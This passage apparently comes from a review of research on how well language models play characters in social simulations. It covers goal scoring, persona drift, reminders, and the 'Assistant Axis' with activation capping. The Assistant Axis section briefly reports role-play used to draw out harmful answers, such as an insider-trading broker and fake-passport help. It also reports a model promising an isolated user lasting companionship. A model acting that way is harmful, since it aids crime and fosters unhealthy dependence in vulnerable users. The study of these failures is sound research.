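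Characters who are friends, relatives or partners see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. On each turn, a character can speak, gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave. The conversation stops after 20 turns if nobody has left.

Each character then receives seven scores.

| Score | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
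| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in line with its profile |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse |
| Money | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost materially |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke laws or norms |

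GPT-4 gave most of these scores. Its goal scores correlated well with human ratings (0.71 when models played the characters and 0.78 when people did). Its believability scores correlated much less well (0.45 and 0.27), even though believability is the most relevant of the seven measures for judging a simulation.

To compare GPT-4 with people, the researchers picked the 20 tasks that looked hardest for it. People played these tasks with GPT-4 or with one another, without knowing which. For achieving their goals, people averaged 6.15 with one another, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 with people. The gap would probably be smaller on tasks not chosen for their difficulty to GPT-4. The comparison also uses only 20 conversations between people and 40 between people and GPT-4.

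GPT-4 lost some points by opening with its target price. As a buyer who hoped to pay $454, it sometimes started by offering exactly $454, so any further haggling took it over its target. A person with the same goal opened at $400. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest taking turns, while people held out for their own choice. GPT-4 also repeated the other person's point before answering it, and used 45.5 words per turn compared with 16.8 for people.

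GPT-4's turns were almost three times as long as people's, yet it scored 9.25 for believability, slightly higher than the people did (9.10 to 9.15). The judge's believability scores therefore aren't a good guide to how people talk.

### What an all-knowing writer gets for free

Naomi's yawn in the car comes from a 2024 comparison by Zhou and colleagues, some of whom had worked on SOTOPIA. They used SOTOPIA's characters and scenarios to test a single writer, separate instances, and, as a compromise, separate instances that could read each other's private information. They ran 450 conversations with each model in each arrangement. The table gives the average goal scores.

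| Arrangement | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instances, private information hidden | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Separate instances, private information visible | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writing both characters | 8.44 | 8.40 |

One of the tasks shows where the advantage comes from. Donovan and Benjamin are strangers at a party, trying to find out whether they have a friend in common without simply listing names. Donovan knows Chris, Chester, Wendell, Demetrius and Jacob. Benjamin knows Joseph, Lillian, Vivian, Murray and Jacob. If Donovan named his friends in random order, he would start with Jacob only a fifth of the time, and would need three names on average to reach him.

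When one model wrote the whole scene, Donovan made a little small talk and asked, "Speaking of friends, do you know Jacob?" Benjamin did, so both characters achieved their goals at once. Donovan seems perceptive only because the model had read both men's lists of friends. When separate instances played the two men, Benjamin named all five of his friends in one question. This worked, but it broke the instruction against listing names and would be an odd thing to say at a party.

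Across the conversations, the shared friend's name first came up an average of 13% of the way through with a single writer and 39% of the way through with separate instances.

Knowledge isn't the only advantage, though. The share of the gap that it explains is roughly

$$\frac{\text{separate, visible} - \text{separate, hidden}}{\text{one writer} - \text{separate, hidden}}$$

which comes to about a third for GPT-3.5 and nearly nine tenths for Mixtral. The rest presumably comes from controlling both characters. This matters most in bargaining, where seeing the seller's target doesn't make the seller accept your offer. A single writer can simply have the seller say yes. Buyers and sellers reached a deal in 94% of the conversations with one writer and 30% of those with separate instances, who tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely. Zhou and colleagues give no matching figure for people,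 so it isn't clear which of the two is closer to real haggling.

The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations that it had written with full knowledge of both characters, then had separate instances play the characters again. The average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and human raters found the conversations as natural as those in which one model wrote both sides. But the trained model made a deal 93% of the time, which suggests it had learned to agree more than to negotiate. It hardly improved at tasks like finding a mutual friend. In one attempt, Donovan asked about Chris, then about Demetrius, without success. The model had learned from the training examples to name one friend early, which is a good strategy only for a speaker who already knows who the mutual friend is.

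A model from late 2026 would surely play the separate characters better. But if it wrote both parts, it would still have Jacob's name in advance, so a newer model doesn't make the all-knowing arrangement a fairer test. Researchers don't always say which arrangement they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, an influential 2023 simulation of a small community, to find that an early version used a single writer for its conversations.

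### Several goals at once

People often have more than one goal in a conversation. Mou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSense*, took situations from film and television scripts, removed details identifying the source, and recast each of 245 situations with five sets of characters. This gave 1,225 scenarios, some with more than two speakers. In one, Emily wants feedback on her leadership and also wants to persuade Jordan to stay at the company. Jordan has private thoughts about her future there, and Emily has to infer them from the conversation.

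Mou and colleagues tested eleven models, of which GPT-4o was the strongest. According to a panel of three model judges, its characters achieved 88% of their goals. Models did worst at competing and resolving conflicts, and their self-assessments were also most likely to count failures as successes on these goals. The researchers report that people who took part in some of the scenarios found them challenging too. Models generally did better with a human partner than with another model, perhaps because people helped the conversation along.

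After each conversation, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the other characters' private information. GPT-4o got 77% right. Mou and colleagues also tested the models on a sample of questions before anyone had spoken, and GPT-4o got 62% of those right, so the conversations may have added only about 15 percentage points. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 33% after the conversations and 35% on the sample without them.

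The same check weakens another of the paper's findings, that most models are bad at keeping secrets. Mou and colleagues counted a secret as lost whenever another character picked the right answer. But GPT-4o could guess most of the answers from the background alone, so a secret could be counted as lost even if the character keeping it gave nothing away.

### Partners who are hard to understand

The characters in SOTOPIA and AgentSense hide things from each other, but they mostly speak clearly. In *Social Veil*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made one of the two speakers hard to understand. They adapted SOTOPIA scenarios into 720 conversations: 180 with no barrier and 180 with each of three barriers. A vague speaker says things like "It might work… you know what I mean." A speaker with different cultural habits says "We'll think about it" and means no. An upset speaker is too emotional to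 explain the problem.

GPT-4o-mini played the difficult speaker, and four small models from 2024 and 2025 took turns as the partner. GPT-4o rated each conversation, including the speakers' mutual understanding on a scale from 1 to 5. Vagueness reduced understanding the most, by 58% on average, while strong emotion did the most damage to the relationship. When GPT-4o-mini also played the partner, vagueness cut mutual understanding from 4.56 to 1.76, but the goal score fell only from 7.60 to 5.61. The characters could evidently get part of what they wanted while barely understanding each other.

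Telling the partner to ask clarifying questions and check its understanding made almost no difference. With Qwen 2.5 7B and a vague speaker, the mutual understanding score was 1.91 without this instruction and 1.90 with it. Training the model on successful conversations raised the score to 2.15, far below the 4.45 reached with a clear speaker. Xuan and colleagues conclude that repairing a misunderstanding takes more skill than a simple instruction can provide.

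Another explanation is that no partner, however skilled, could have cleared up the confusion. The instructions for the difficult speaker included ways to block understanding, such as withholding confirmation, so a partner could ask Julia's kind of question, "Do you mean X or Y?", and never get a straight answer. In everyday life, a vague friend will usually clarify when asked. People rated 120 of the conversations and agreed closely with GPT-4o about the confusion, but no person played the partner, so we can't tell from the low scores whether a person would have coped better.

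### Choosing what to say in a story

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) do provide a human comparison in *SOCIALEVAL*, but without free conversation. They hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories in Chinese, then translated them into English. In one, bullies corner a boy called Ming Qin in a school toilet and demand money, and his goal is to escape the bullying safely. If he threatens to call a teacher, they beat him up and take the money. If he hands it over, he gets away for the moment and can ask a teacher for help. A player chooses between about two lines at each branch. Stories have 9.5 endings on average, of which only 1.4 achieve the goal.

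The study also has 2,493 multiple-choice questions about interpersonal skills, such as which line would best persuade the bullies to let Ming go. Nineteen models and 20 graduate students took both tests. The table gives the results in Chinese, with the best model in each row.

| | Average person | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal skill questions | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Story goals, all | 61.8% | 47.1% |
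| Story goals, cooperative or helpful | 64.9% | 54.3% |
| Story goals, competitive | 55.0% | 32.5% |
| Story goals, antisocial | 51.3% | 29.7% |

The best models were close to people at recognising a skilful line but well behind at choosing lines that led to the right ending. The gap was widest when the protagonist was competing with others or trying to harm them. The results for antisocial stories are rough, because there were only 20 such stories and each student played only 14 stories overall, but they fit the earlier evidence that models have trouble playing schemers.

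Zhou and colleagues argue that models choose friendly options even when these lead to failure. They looked at stories in which a model had failed and people had succeeded, and compared the choices at the points where the two had diverged. Llama 3.1 70B chose a positive line 65% of the time, compared with 38% for people. But DeepSeek-R1, which had the best overall score, chose one only 39% of the time and still failed in these stories, so excessive friendliness can't be the whole explanation. R1 may have been worse than people at predicting how the other characters would react.

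It is also unclear how well these choices predict what a model would say without options to choose from. When Zhou and colleagues had several models write the protagonist's next line freely in Chinese, about a third of the lines didn't resemble any of the options.

### Reading a situation well and answering it badly

*SOCIALEVAL* uses invented stories to separate skill from outcome. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) does something similar with 2,221 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Each conversation ends with a message that is awkward to answer, such as a hint, a sarcastic remark, a rejection or a test of someone's commitment. Eight models and one human expert, a graduate student with a background in psychology, replied to 312 of these conversations.

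Each model replied once directly and once after writing an analysis of the other person's motives and feelings and its own aims and strategy. Three annotators scored each reply and each part of the analysis 0, 5 or 10. They also chose which reply they preferred, without knowing which one had followed the analysis.

| | Reading of the other person's motive | Choice of strategy | Direct reply | Reply after analysis | Analysed reply preferred |
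|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.68 | 7.11 | 6.40 | 6.13 | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.04 | 6.99 | 5.94 | 5.73 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.62 | 6.80 | 5.28 | 5.32 | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.50 | 7.37 | 5.37 | 5.07 | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 7.06 | 4.54 | 5.07 | 48.6% |

Gemini and the Claude models explained the other person's motives much better than the expert did, but the expert wrote better replies than any model. When choosing a strategy, the models scored about the same as the expert. So their problems may start when they decide what to do about the other person's feelings, before they write the reply.

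The models' advantage at analysis is probably smaller than it looks. Full marks required "deep insight", and the models wrote longer and more detailed analyses, while the expert tended to write down a first impression. Someone can understand a friend well without being able to write a detailed analysis. There was also only one expert, and another might have scored quite differently on either task.

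For all eight models, replies written after an analysis lost to direct replies more often than they won. In one case the analysis recommended changing the subject, and the model did so abruptly. Its direct reply had changed the subject gracefully, turning a negotiation about a phone call into light chat. Yet analysis raised the average scores of GPT-4o (by half a point), Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 2.5 Max. This could happen if it greatly improved a few terrible replies while making many decent ones a little stiffer. The expert's replies also got slightly worse after a written analysis, so the five-part form may have hurt the replies as much as reasoning itself did. Current models that reason privately don't have to fill in such a form.

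The models' analyses were weakest for euphemism, ambiguity, sarcasm and vagueness, which matches the results of the tests of implied meaning. They were strongest when the other person was openly testing someone's worth or commitment.

A newer test, *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gap between reading and replying persists. It tests fifteen models, led by GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8, on 5,702 invented scenarios. In one, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets a former colleague, Jamie, whose department is shrinking. Jamie mentions answering emails at two in the morning, and the model must write what Alex thinks is going on in Jamie's mind and then Alex's reply. Human annotators compared the models in pairs and explained their preferences.

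Six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments concerned what the character said or did. Many were complaints that it had failed to calm a conflict or settle a matter. Wang and colleagues conclude that models already perceive social cues and that their main weakness is acting on them. That may be right, but the number of complaints is weak evidence for it, because a clumsy reply is easier to criticise than a subtle misreading. The comments on the models' understanding of other people were also mostly negative. The annotators were comparing models with one another, so the results don't show how close any model comes to behaving like a person.

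### Does reaching a goal make a character human-like?

When a buyer and a seller want incompatible prices for a chair, they sometimes fail to agree, lose their tempers or concede more than they meant to. People who played with one another on SOTOPIA's hard tasks scored 6.15 out of 10 for achieving their goals. A model that scored 9 would negotiate better than these people but imitate them less accurately. The human replies in *SI-Bench* averaged 6.40 for a similar reason, since full marks went to replies that took charge of the conversation and conveyed charm, and most people's messages do neither.

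Goal scores are still useful when there is a human score to compare them with. GPT-4's low score as a buyer led the researchers to notice that it had an unrealistic habit of opening with its best offer. But models can get the same score in very different ways. *ZenGen* (2026) points out that a model can earn credit for being agreeable or cautious without understanding the relationship or what each person knows.

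The *ZenGen* team's own test, SoMBench, is designed to separate these abilities by asking several questions about each of 284 scenarios. Some questions put the model in a participant's position and others in an observer's, which can reveal whether it is using information its character couldn't have, the mistake that made Donovan look so perceptive. The best of 20 models answered 72% of the 3,481 questions correctly. But because the test only asks questions about scenarios, a good score wouldn't show that a model could keep Maya's secret out of Tom's replies during a conversation.

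The distinction between succeeding and behaving like a person also matters for training. *SocialRL* (2026) trains models through simulated social conversations and evaluates them on SOTOPIA and AgentSense, using measures that include goals achieved and changes in the relationship. This training makes sense for an assistant that will negotiate on someone's behalf, but it could easily make a model worse at playing an ordinary buyer, who might forget to haggle or pay too much because the seller seems nice.

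A better way to test a simulation would be to give the same private instructions to pairs of people and pairs of models, then compare how their conversations unfold. For the antique chair, researchers could record the opening offers, the share of pairs that reach a deal, the final prices and how often someone walks off. For Maya and Tom, they could record how often Tom asks why Maya needs the lift and how often she tells him.

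## How long does a character keep its configured style?

Suppose a designer creates Erik, a baker who works nights, takes language literally and rarely writes more than six words. When a user first asks how work was, Erik replies, "Fine. Sold out by nine." Sixty messages later, the user asks again and Erik replies, "Honestly, it was a marathon, but seeing the regulars' faces light up makes it all worth it! How was yours?"

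Erik hasn't contradicted any facts about himself. He is still a baker and still works nights. If the user asked him to describe his own manner, he might well answer, "Literal. Brief." But he no longer writes that way. People use "consistency" to mean keeping the facts straight, giving the same account of oneself, or keeping the same manner of speaking, and a test of one can easily miss a failure of another. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposed framework for judging whether an AI system keeps a stable identity, also separates keeping a style from keeping a role.

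To detect drift in a character's style, researchers have to measure the same character at several points in a conversation. NeuroBridge's literal character used a metaphor once or twice, which isn't enough to show whether its style was changing.

### Drift within eight rounds

In an influential early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one copy might be told to reply only in French and the other to respond to everything with joy. To test the French-speaking copy at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a program to estimate the probability that the answer was in French.

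Li and colleagues wrote 100 such instructions and ran 200 conversations between randomly paired copies of Llama 2 70B. The model drifted significantly from its own instructions within eight rounds and gradually began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models date from 2023, so the speed of the drift is now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers' proposed explanation is still influential.

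To produce each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model produces token $t$, and the system prompt is $n$ tokens long, the prompt's share of the attention is

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{t,i}$$

In Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would instead shrink smoothly as the transcript grew. Li and colleagues call the observed pattern attention decay and explain it with a simplified mathematical model. In their account, a language model's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal representation, while a partner's words can move the conversation away from the prompt.

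Attention decay could accompany drift without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, the researchers increased the prompt's share of attention directly, using a method called split-softmax. It replaces $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, for example, a 9% share rises to 30%. This made the model follow its instructions for longer, which supports the explanation, but stronger settings also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. For a given drop in that score, split-softmax kept the model following its instructions at least as well as the two alternatives they tried, one of which was repeating the system prompt (the next section compares such reminders).

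### Describing a character and acting like one

In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues compared what a character said about itself with how it behaved. They had seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, play people with strong, moderate or few signs of ADHD, such as inattention, restlessness and impulsiveness. Each character talked about its working day for 18 turns with a neutral listener. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the character filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three model judges, who hadn't seen its description, filled in the observer's version. Scores on both versions range from 0 to 36.

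| Signs of ADHD in the description | Self-description, turn 6 → turn 18 | Behaviour, turn 6 → turn 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 28.2 → 28.4 | 17.5 → 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 → 16.8 | 13.2 → 10.8 |
| Few | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| No description given | 14.9 → 15.3 | 1.4 → 1.8 |

The characters kept describing themselves the same way, but their behaviour showed less of their configured style over time. For characters with strong signs, the behaviour score fell by 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

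The last row gives reason to doubt self-reports in general. Models given no character description reported nearly as many symptoms as the moderate characters did, but the judges saw almost none in the models' writing. Similarly, the story characters that Zhang and colleagues interviewed gave answers that fitted their descriptions much better than their decisions did.

Five psychologists agreed closely with the model judges' behaviour scores on 20 texts, but those texts were single accounts of a working day, not conversations. The judges agreed with one another less as the conversations went on. They also rated all the text so far, so the scores at turn 18 still included the early turns. If the judges weighed all the text equally, the scores for the last few turns alone would have fallen further than the table shows.

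The researchers addressed this last problem in a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), by having the judges rate only the three most recent exchanges. Five models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played students talking about their school day over nine exchanges. In half of the conversations, another model asked open questions without a script. In the rest, the questions came from a script about a lecture, group work and homework. The behaviour score of students with strong signs fell by 4.0 points in the open conversations and by 0.1 in the scripted ones.

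So the characters may not have lost their configured style in the open conversations. A student who is talking about lunch has fewer occasions to mention a lost worksheet, and a judge can't rate symptoms that don't come up. The scripted conversations kept returning to situations where inattention shows. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the script may also have prompted the symptoms mechanically, and that a stable character can still be an inaccurate picture of a real student.

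This defence works less well for Erik, because he can be brief in every message, whatever the topic. If his messages grow from five words to thirty, a lack of opportunities to be brief can't explain the change.

### Evidence about style itself

Little of the research on drift measures how a character talks. The instructions in the 2024 study covered the character to play, but also languages, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember. The ADHD studies measured traits. Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) write in *ConvoDrift* that how style evolves within conversations is underexplored, and that most datasets for controlling style cover single sentences or assume that the style never changes. Their dataset contains conversations whose tone shifts on purpose, so it doesn't test whether a character can keep the same tone.

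*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) scored style separately. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe. A model judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 on style, knowledge of the character's background, and whether it stayed in character by not mentioning that it was a language model. All three ratings declined, and they declined faster when the user wanted practical help.

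As the conversations went on, the characters' answers became more like those of the model with no character assigned. The researchers used software to find word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the model's ordinary ones, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston. By the end of the conversations, the software found 41% fewer of these patterns. After 102 rounds of mostly practical requests, one model playing the vampire Lestat answered a question about a drug with "Here's a breakdown of what it is". That answer could be consistent with Lestat's biography and still not sound like him. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted.

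In this study, the characters' descriptions of themselves also changed. In personality interviews, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards the model's own. Questionnaire results stayed stable in the ADHD studies, but those conversations were much shorter and most of the models were stronger. When a questionnaire asks directly about symptoms, a model can also easily look up the answers in its instructions. So self-description probably lasts longer than behaviour, but it doesn't last indefinitely.

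*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) comes closest to testing a character like Erik. The researchers instructed three models from 2024 and 2025 to be either sarcastic or "cold", meaning helpful but distant, with no empathy or flattery. Each model replied to 100 scripts of 100 user messages about entertainment, money, medicine and mental health, in each style and again with no style instruction for comparison. A model judge rated all 90,000 replies. As the conversations went on, the cold characters grew warmer and the sarcastic ones milder.

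Because every version received the same messages, Reani and colleagues could compare each character with the model's ordinary behaviour at the same point. But because the script was fixed, the simulated user never reacted to being snubbed or mocked, whereas a person would. The judge rated features such as empathic language, negative emotion and attempts to seem human, but not length or figurative language. A cold character could therefore have scored as consistently cold while writing far more than Erik would or using metaphors he would question.

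Similarly, *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports that models that converse aloud gradually lost a speaking style they had been told to use, even though they remembered it fairly well, much as Erik described himself as brief while writing thirty words. Putting the style instruction in the system prompt didn't help the models.

### The Assistant Axis

These characters seem to slide back towards the Assistant, the default character that post-training produces. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a jester or a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. They also had it answer the same questions as itself. After discarding answers in which the model hadn't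 taken on the role, they averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the Assistant:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles. Lu and colleagues call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model is behaving as the Assistant. Jeong and colleagues used a similar subtraction to find their direction for the user's role.

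To check that the axis worked as expected, the researchers pushed the models along it. When they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, its normal answer was that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Pushing too far often produced mystical, theatrical prose, so a model can be far from the Assistant without being a convincing person.

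Lu and colleagues then tracked the models, with no role assigned, through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about whether AI is conscious. This sometimes led to alarming replies, as when Qwen promised an isolated user that it would be with them forever and didn't suggest talking to anyone else.

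The researchers' remedy, activation capping, leaves a reply alone unless it falls too far from the Assistant. If $h$ stands for the activations at one layer of the model and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along the axis and $v$ has been scaled to length 1. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. A reply at 12 stays where it is, and a reply at 6 moves up to 10. When users tried to get harmful answers by assigning the model a role, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The tests covered no frontier models and none that reason before answering.

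Lu and colleagues use "drift" to mean movement away from the Assistant, but role-play often fails because the model moves towards it. Activation capping could make a model worse at playing Erik, because it is designed to keep the model from taking on another persona. The same formula can also set an upper limit, which would keep a character from getting too close to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues mention this version but don't report testing it on characters that people want to keep.

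One of their case studies does show a character sliding back. A user told Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading, which moved it far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's past kept it there. But when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, Qwen moved back towards the Assistant, and by the end it refused to help with a fake passport half the time. The slide was fortunate here, but Erik could slide back too if a user spends an evening asking him about sourdough. The result also fits the faster decline that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found when users made practical requests.

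If the user instead told Erik about a painful divorce, the model might move away from the Assistant and still not sound like Erik, who is a man of few words. It might become a talkative, intimate companion, as Qwen did with its isolated user.

### Where two models end up

Conversations between two models are useful for studying where drift leads because no human redirects them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and removed the differences due to topic.

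Debates between copies of the same model started out similar across models, then diverged as each model settled into its own style, whatever the topic. This also happened when the copies were not assigned opposing sides. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to comment on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 stayed argumentative, and Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, sounded forceful while agreeing with nearly everything.

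When two different models debated, they usually ended up closer in style than when each talked to itself, with the gap shrinking by 24% on average. It shrank by 68% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano and not at all between Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Often, one model influenced the other more than it was influenced. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way from its usual endpoint to its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Claude's partners also began commenting on the conversation more, and partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. The models also moved in directions unrelated to their partners, so they weren't simply averaging their styles.

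Ko and Geiping also recount a case that Anthropic described in 2025. In more than 90% of open conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and finally to exchanging little more than symbols. Each copy may have replied slightly more warmly than the other, so that the warmth built up over the conversation.

None of these models had a configured style, so the results don't show how well Erik would keep his. They do suggest that if he lost it while one model played both him and a talkative friend, the two might end up sounding like that model's debates with itself. If different models played them, the style Erik ended up with might depend on which model was easier to influence.

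### Why do characters drift?

The simplest explanation is the one already given for Tom, that the growing transcript outweighs a short description. The models could still read the description, because even the longest conversations that Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran fitted comfortably within their context windows. The split-softmax experiment is the best evidence that attention plays a part. But weaker attention to the prompt explains only why a character loses its style, not why it becomes more like the Assistant or the person it is talking to.

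The transcript probably affects how long a character keeps its configured style, because the model's own earlier replies act as examples. If the character sends one chatty message, its next reply has a chatty example to follow. When the transcript doesn't strongly suggest a style, the model uses a default from post-training.

The latest message also matters. Lu and colleagues found that the content of a user's message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but predicted little of how far the model would move from its previous reply. So Erik might turn chatty because someone asked for a recipe, and become terse again when the subject changed. The latest message can't be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues each put the same questions to a model after conversations of different lengths,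 and the model followed its instructions less faithfully after longer ones.

### People change their manner too

A character who never varied would also be unrealistic. For *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025), ten Americans aged 18 to 25 each messaged two partners for about three weeks. The researchers measured how each participant expressed emotion with each partner, including how often they reflected on their feelings, asked follow-up questions and showed empathy. Some behaved much the same with both partners and others changed a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between partners in how often a participant reflected on their feelings ranged from 0.07 to 0.66.

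Lee and colleagues also compared these people with the speakers in an earlier collection of long conversations written by a model. The simulated speakers were more alike, showed a narrower range of emotions and were too empathetic. They also tended to sound close from the start, while real pairs became more intimate gradually. So if Erik is a little warmer after three weeks of daily messages, that change may be realistic.

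The drift in the other studies is still a problem. The simulated characters mostly moved towards one shared manner, some within a single conversation, whereas people change in different ways depending on who they are and whom they are talking to. Characters who all loosen up in the same way will soon be hard to tell apart. REALTALK is also small and measures emotional expression, so it doesn't show how much a terse person's messages normally vary in length.

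Lee and colleagues also had a model predict each participant's next message. Its predictions became emotionally more like the participant when it was trained on that person's messages to their other partner, but not when it was given more of the conversation. After the training, its predictions matched the real messages on whether they were reflective 77% of the time, up from 62%, and on whether they sought clarification or followed something up 62% of the time, up from 40%. Some of a person's manner may therefore carry over from one friend to another, although the model may also have learned how young people text in general.

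## What helps a character stay in style?

If Erik the baker starts writing thirty-word messages, his designer can remind the model during the conversation who he is, or train the model so that it needs fewer reminders. Reminders require far fewer resources. They are also the main option for anyone using a commercial model, because training, split-softmax and limits on the Assistant Axis usually require access to the model's internal workings.

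### Reminders in the middle of a conversation

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reminder across 1,200 conversations. The team, which includes the researchers behind the earlier ADHD studies, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each play students with strong or moderate signs of ADHD who told a friend about their school day. DeepSeek always played the friend. Each conversation had 28 turns, split evenly between the two.

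After every four turns there was a checkpoint, seven in all, at which all four models rated the student's behaviour in those turns without seeing the student's description. They scored each of 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. The researchers averaged the four models' scores for each symptom and added up the averages for a total between 0 and 54.

In one condition, the student got no help. In two others, after the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints, the software inserted either the student's full description or a two-sentence reminder to keep to it. Two "adaptive" conditions used the same texts, but only when the student's score had moved by about 4.3 points or more from its first-checkpoint score.

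The last condition was also adaptive, but DeepSeek, acting as a monitor, wrote new text each time. It received the description, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current score with its score at the first checkpoint, then told the student in two to four sentences which behaviour to show more or less of. For instance, if a student no longer seemed distracted, the monitor might tell it to lose track partway through a story about group work. In every condition, the inserted text affected only the student's next reply and then disappeared from the transcript.

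| Inserted text | Average score, first → last checkpoint | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, adaptive | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about the behaviour that had slipped, adaptive | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

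The last column covers only the decline after the second checkpoint, because no inserted text could have had an effect before then. Over the whole conversation, students who received specific instructions lost 7.7 points on average, compared with 19.9 for students without help, which is still a 61% reduction. Based on the researchers' fitted rates, they lost about six of those 7.7 points before the first instruction. The instructions therefore prevented most of the later decline but didn't restore the student's opening manner, although that was their aim.

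Adaptive timing had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. It also used more insertions, typically five for the short reminder and four for the full description, compared with three on the fixed schedule. One problem is that an adaptive system can act only after the character has changed. But the trigger went off at nearly every opportunity, which made the timing close to a fixed schedule, so a better threshold might give a different result.

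The benefit of a fixed text also faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average between checkpoints when the software had inserted the full description, and fell by 5.2 points when it hadn't. The 5.2-point drop includes the steep fall at the start, so it exaggerates the difference. Inserting the description five times instead of three hardly changed the final score.

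### Did the students improve, or only their scores?

The monitor's instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. If a student's restlessness score had dropped, an instruction to fidget could lead the student to write that its leg wouldn't stop bouncing, and the judges would raise the score. This is fine if the student is now more convincing, but a student that mechanically recited symptoms would also score well. Leins and colleagues didn't measure whether the conversations sounded natural or relied on stereotypes.

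The judges agreed closely, but they were the same four models that played the students, and no person rated the conversations. Models trained on similar text may share a mistaken idea of how ADHD shows in conversation. The target was the student's own early behaviour, so a student who began as a caricature would get instructions to remain one.

It is also unclear how much of the original decline was a fault. The friend kept the conversation on schoolwork, so the symptoms could have come up, but a real student might describe what went wrong that day first and then calm down. Without human conversations for comparison, nobody can say what the final score should have been.

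Unlike the other texts, the specific instructions named a behaviour, were based on the latest messages and came from a second model. The researchers didn't test these features separately or try such instructions on a fixed schedule. The result is promising, but it doesn't prove that naming the behaviour was what helped.

### Training for consistency

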